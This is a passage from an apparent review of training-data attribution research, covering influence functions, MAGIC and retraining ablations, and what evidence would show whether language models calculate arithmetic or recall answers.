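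This does not refute the Cohere study. Kim and colleagues examined fine-tuning examples, and they note that how pretraining documents influence a model's responses is a separate question. They also used plain gradient similarity, without the curvature correction that influence functions include. And when the answer is only "B" or "True", its gradient can reflect little of a calculation.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning, which the Cohere study left out. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on mathematics and code, then measured each example's influence on correct answers. Examples from each subject helped with the other, and harder mathematics problems had more influence on both subjects than easier ones. This goes further than Ruis and colleagues' finding that influence was shared only within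 a task, although the category averages could reflect shared formatting.

They tested a similar finding by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on harder mathematics problems and easier coding tasks. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 20%, and accuracy on a coding benchmark rose from 33.8% to 35.3%. These gains amount to three more correct answers out of 30 on AIME and six more out of about 400 on the coding benchmark, so chance could explain much of them. In the mathematics solutions, the most influential tokens were logical connecting words. A solution's high influence score may therefore reflect its wording more than its arithmetic.

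### Attribution checked by retraining

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested data attribution on arithmetic in models small enough to retrain. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch on an even mix of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The training problems had either one operation or a multiplication followed by an addition. The 200 test problems put the addition first, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3 to get 156. Models trained only on web text solved none of them, while the larger model trained on the mix eventually solved all 200.

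The researchers used MAGIC, which differentiates through training. The calculation overflowed over the smaller model's full training run. After they limited the size of the values, MAGIC's predictions had rank correlations of only 0.17 to 0.22 with the results of retraining. Over stretches of 100 steps in the larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. Attribution can therefore predict which examples matter for arithmetic over short stretches of training, even when it fails for the full run.

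But the rankings of individual passages did not carry over to other training runs. When the researchers changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimizer, the correlation between rankings was between −0.01 and 0.09. Differences between training runs could also explain a result in the Cohere study, where the scores for the same questions had an average correlation of only 0.02 between the 7B and 35B models. Ruis and colleagues took this to mean that the larger model learns from different data, but the correlation might have been just as low between two models of the same size.

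Results for whole types of training text were more stable. Lee and colleagues removed one type at a time and continued training the larger model from a point where it could solve 17 of the 200 test problems. Each removal took out an eighth of the passages, and they ran every condition three times.

| Text removed | Example | Problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | – | 148 |
| Worked examples | Labelled steps leading to a final answer | 0 |
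| Single calculations | 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code | x = 17, then x = x × 2 | 139 |
| Calculations in words | "Multiply by 2 to get 34" | 143.7 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the score of zero may reflect a loss of the format as well as the method. The loss when single calculations were left out suggests that a model can use remembered or practised facts within a longer procedure.

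Worked examples and single calculations were each more than twice as common as usual among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. In the Cohere study, code was also common at both ends of the rankings. Researchers can measure the overall effect of a type of text by removing it from the training data, but not by looking at its share of the top-ranked passages.

Removing code made little difference here, but this code only traced calculations with particular numbers, whereas the slope function was general. Code also helped in another experiment, where a small model trained first on code and then for 800 steps on arithmetic solved 130 test problems. A model trained first on web text solved 26 after the same arithmetic training. Attribution scores computed only for the arithmetic phase could not have shown the effect of the earlier training on code.

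### Evidence needed for a claim about ability

No attribution study so far has enough evidence to settle whether a model can do arithmetic.

| Study | Training text scored | Rare and common operands compared | Wrong answers | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruis and colleagues | 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text | No | Some, but not studied separately from correct ones | Only for separate fine-tuning tasks |
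| Kou and colleagues | The fine-tuning data | No | No | One altered dataset |
| Lee and colleagues | Short stretches of training | No | Problems the model could not yet solve, scored by the correct answer | Yes |

To rule out that a model recalled an equation, researchers need to find every copy of it in the pretraining and fine-tuning data, as they could with Olmo 3, and estimate the copies' combined effect. A sample of the data can support the narrower claim that certain worked examples affect an answer, but it cannot show that the model did not need a page outside the sample.

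The questions should include rare and common operands of similar size and difficulty. Researchers should score only the digits of the answer, or the difference between the correct answer and a likely wrong one, so that the wording of the solution does not dominate the score. If the same worked examples influence the answers to both kinds of question, but accuracy is lower on rare operands, the model probably has a shared procedure that works less well on them. If copies of the equation influence the answers for common operands and nothing similar helps with rare ones, the model is more likely to be recalling answers.

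A claim that a model cannot calculate needs evidence from its wrong answers. If GPT-J answers 462 for 23 × 18, data attribution can compare the training text that makes 462 more probable with the text that favours the correct answer, 414. Influence from pages where 462 often appears near 23 and 18 would point to association, while influence from similar worked problems would suggest a faulty procedure. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traced wrong tokens in OLMo 2's working to common combinations in the model's corpus, but it used co-occurrence counts, which cannot establish a cause.

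Researchers then need to check the result by removing the identified examples and retraining the model with several random seeds, measuring accuracy as well as probability. If removing every copy of 23 × 18 = 414 makes the model get only that product wrong, it was relying on recall. If the model still answers 414 without those copies, but fails on many products when worked multiplications in various formats are removed, it was probably using a procedure.

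Even then, attribution can show where an answer came from but not how many other problems the model can solve. Supporting a claim about multiplication in general also requires testing the model on products kept out of training, with more than one kind of prompt, because prompts without solved examples greatly understated GPT-J's ability to add.
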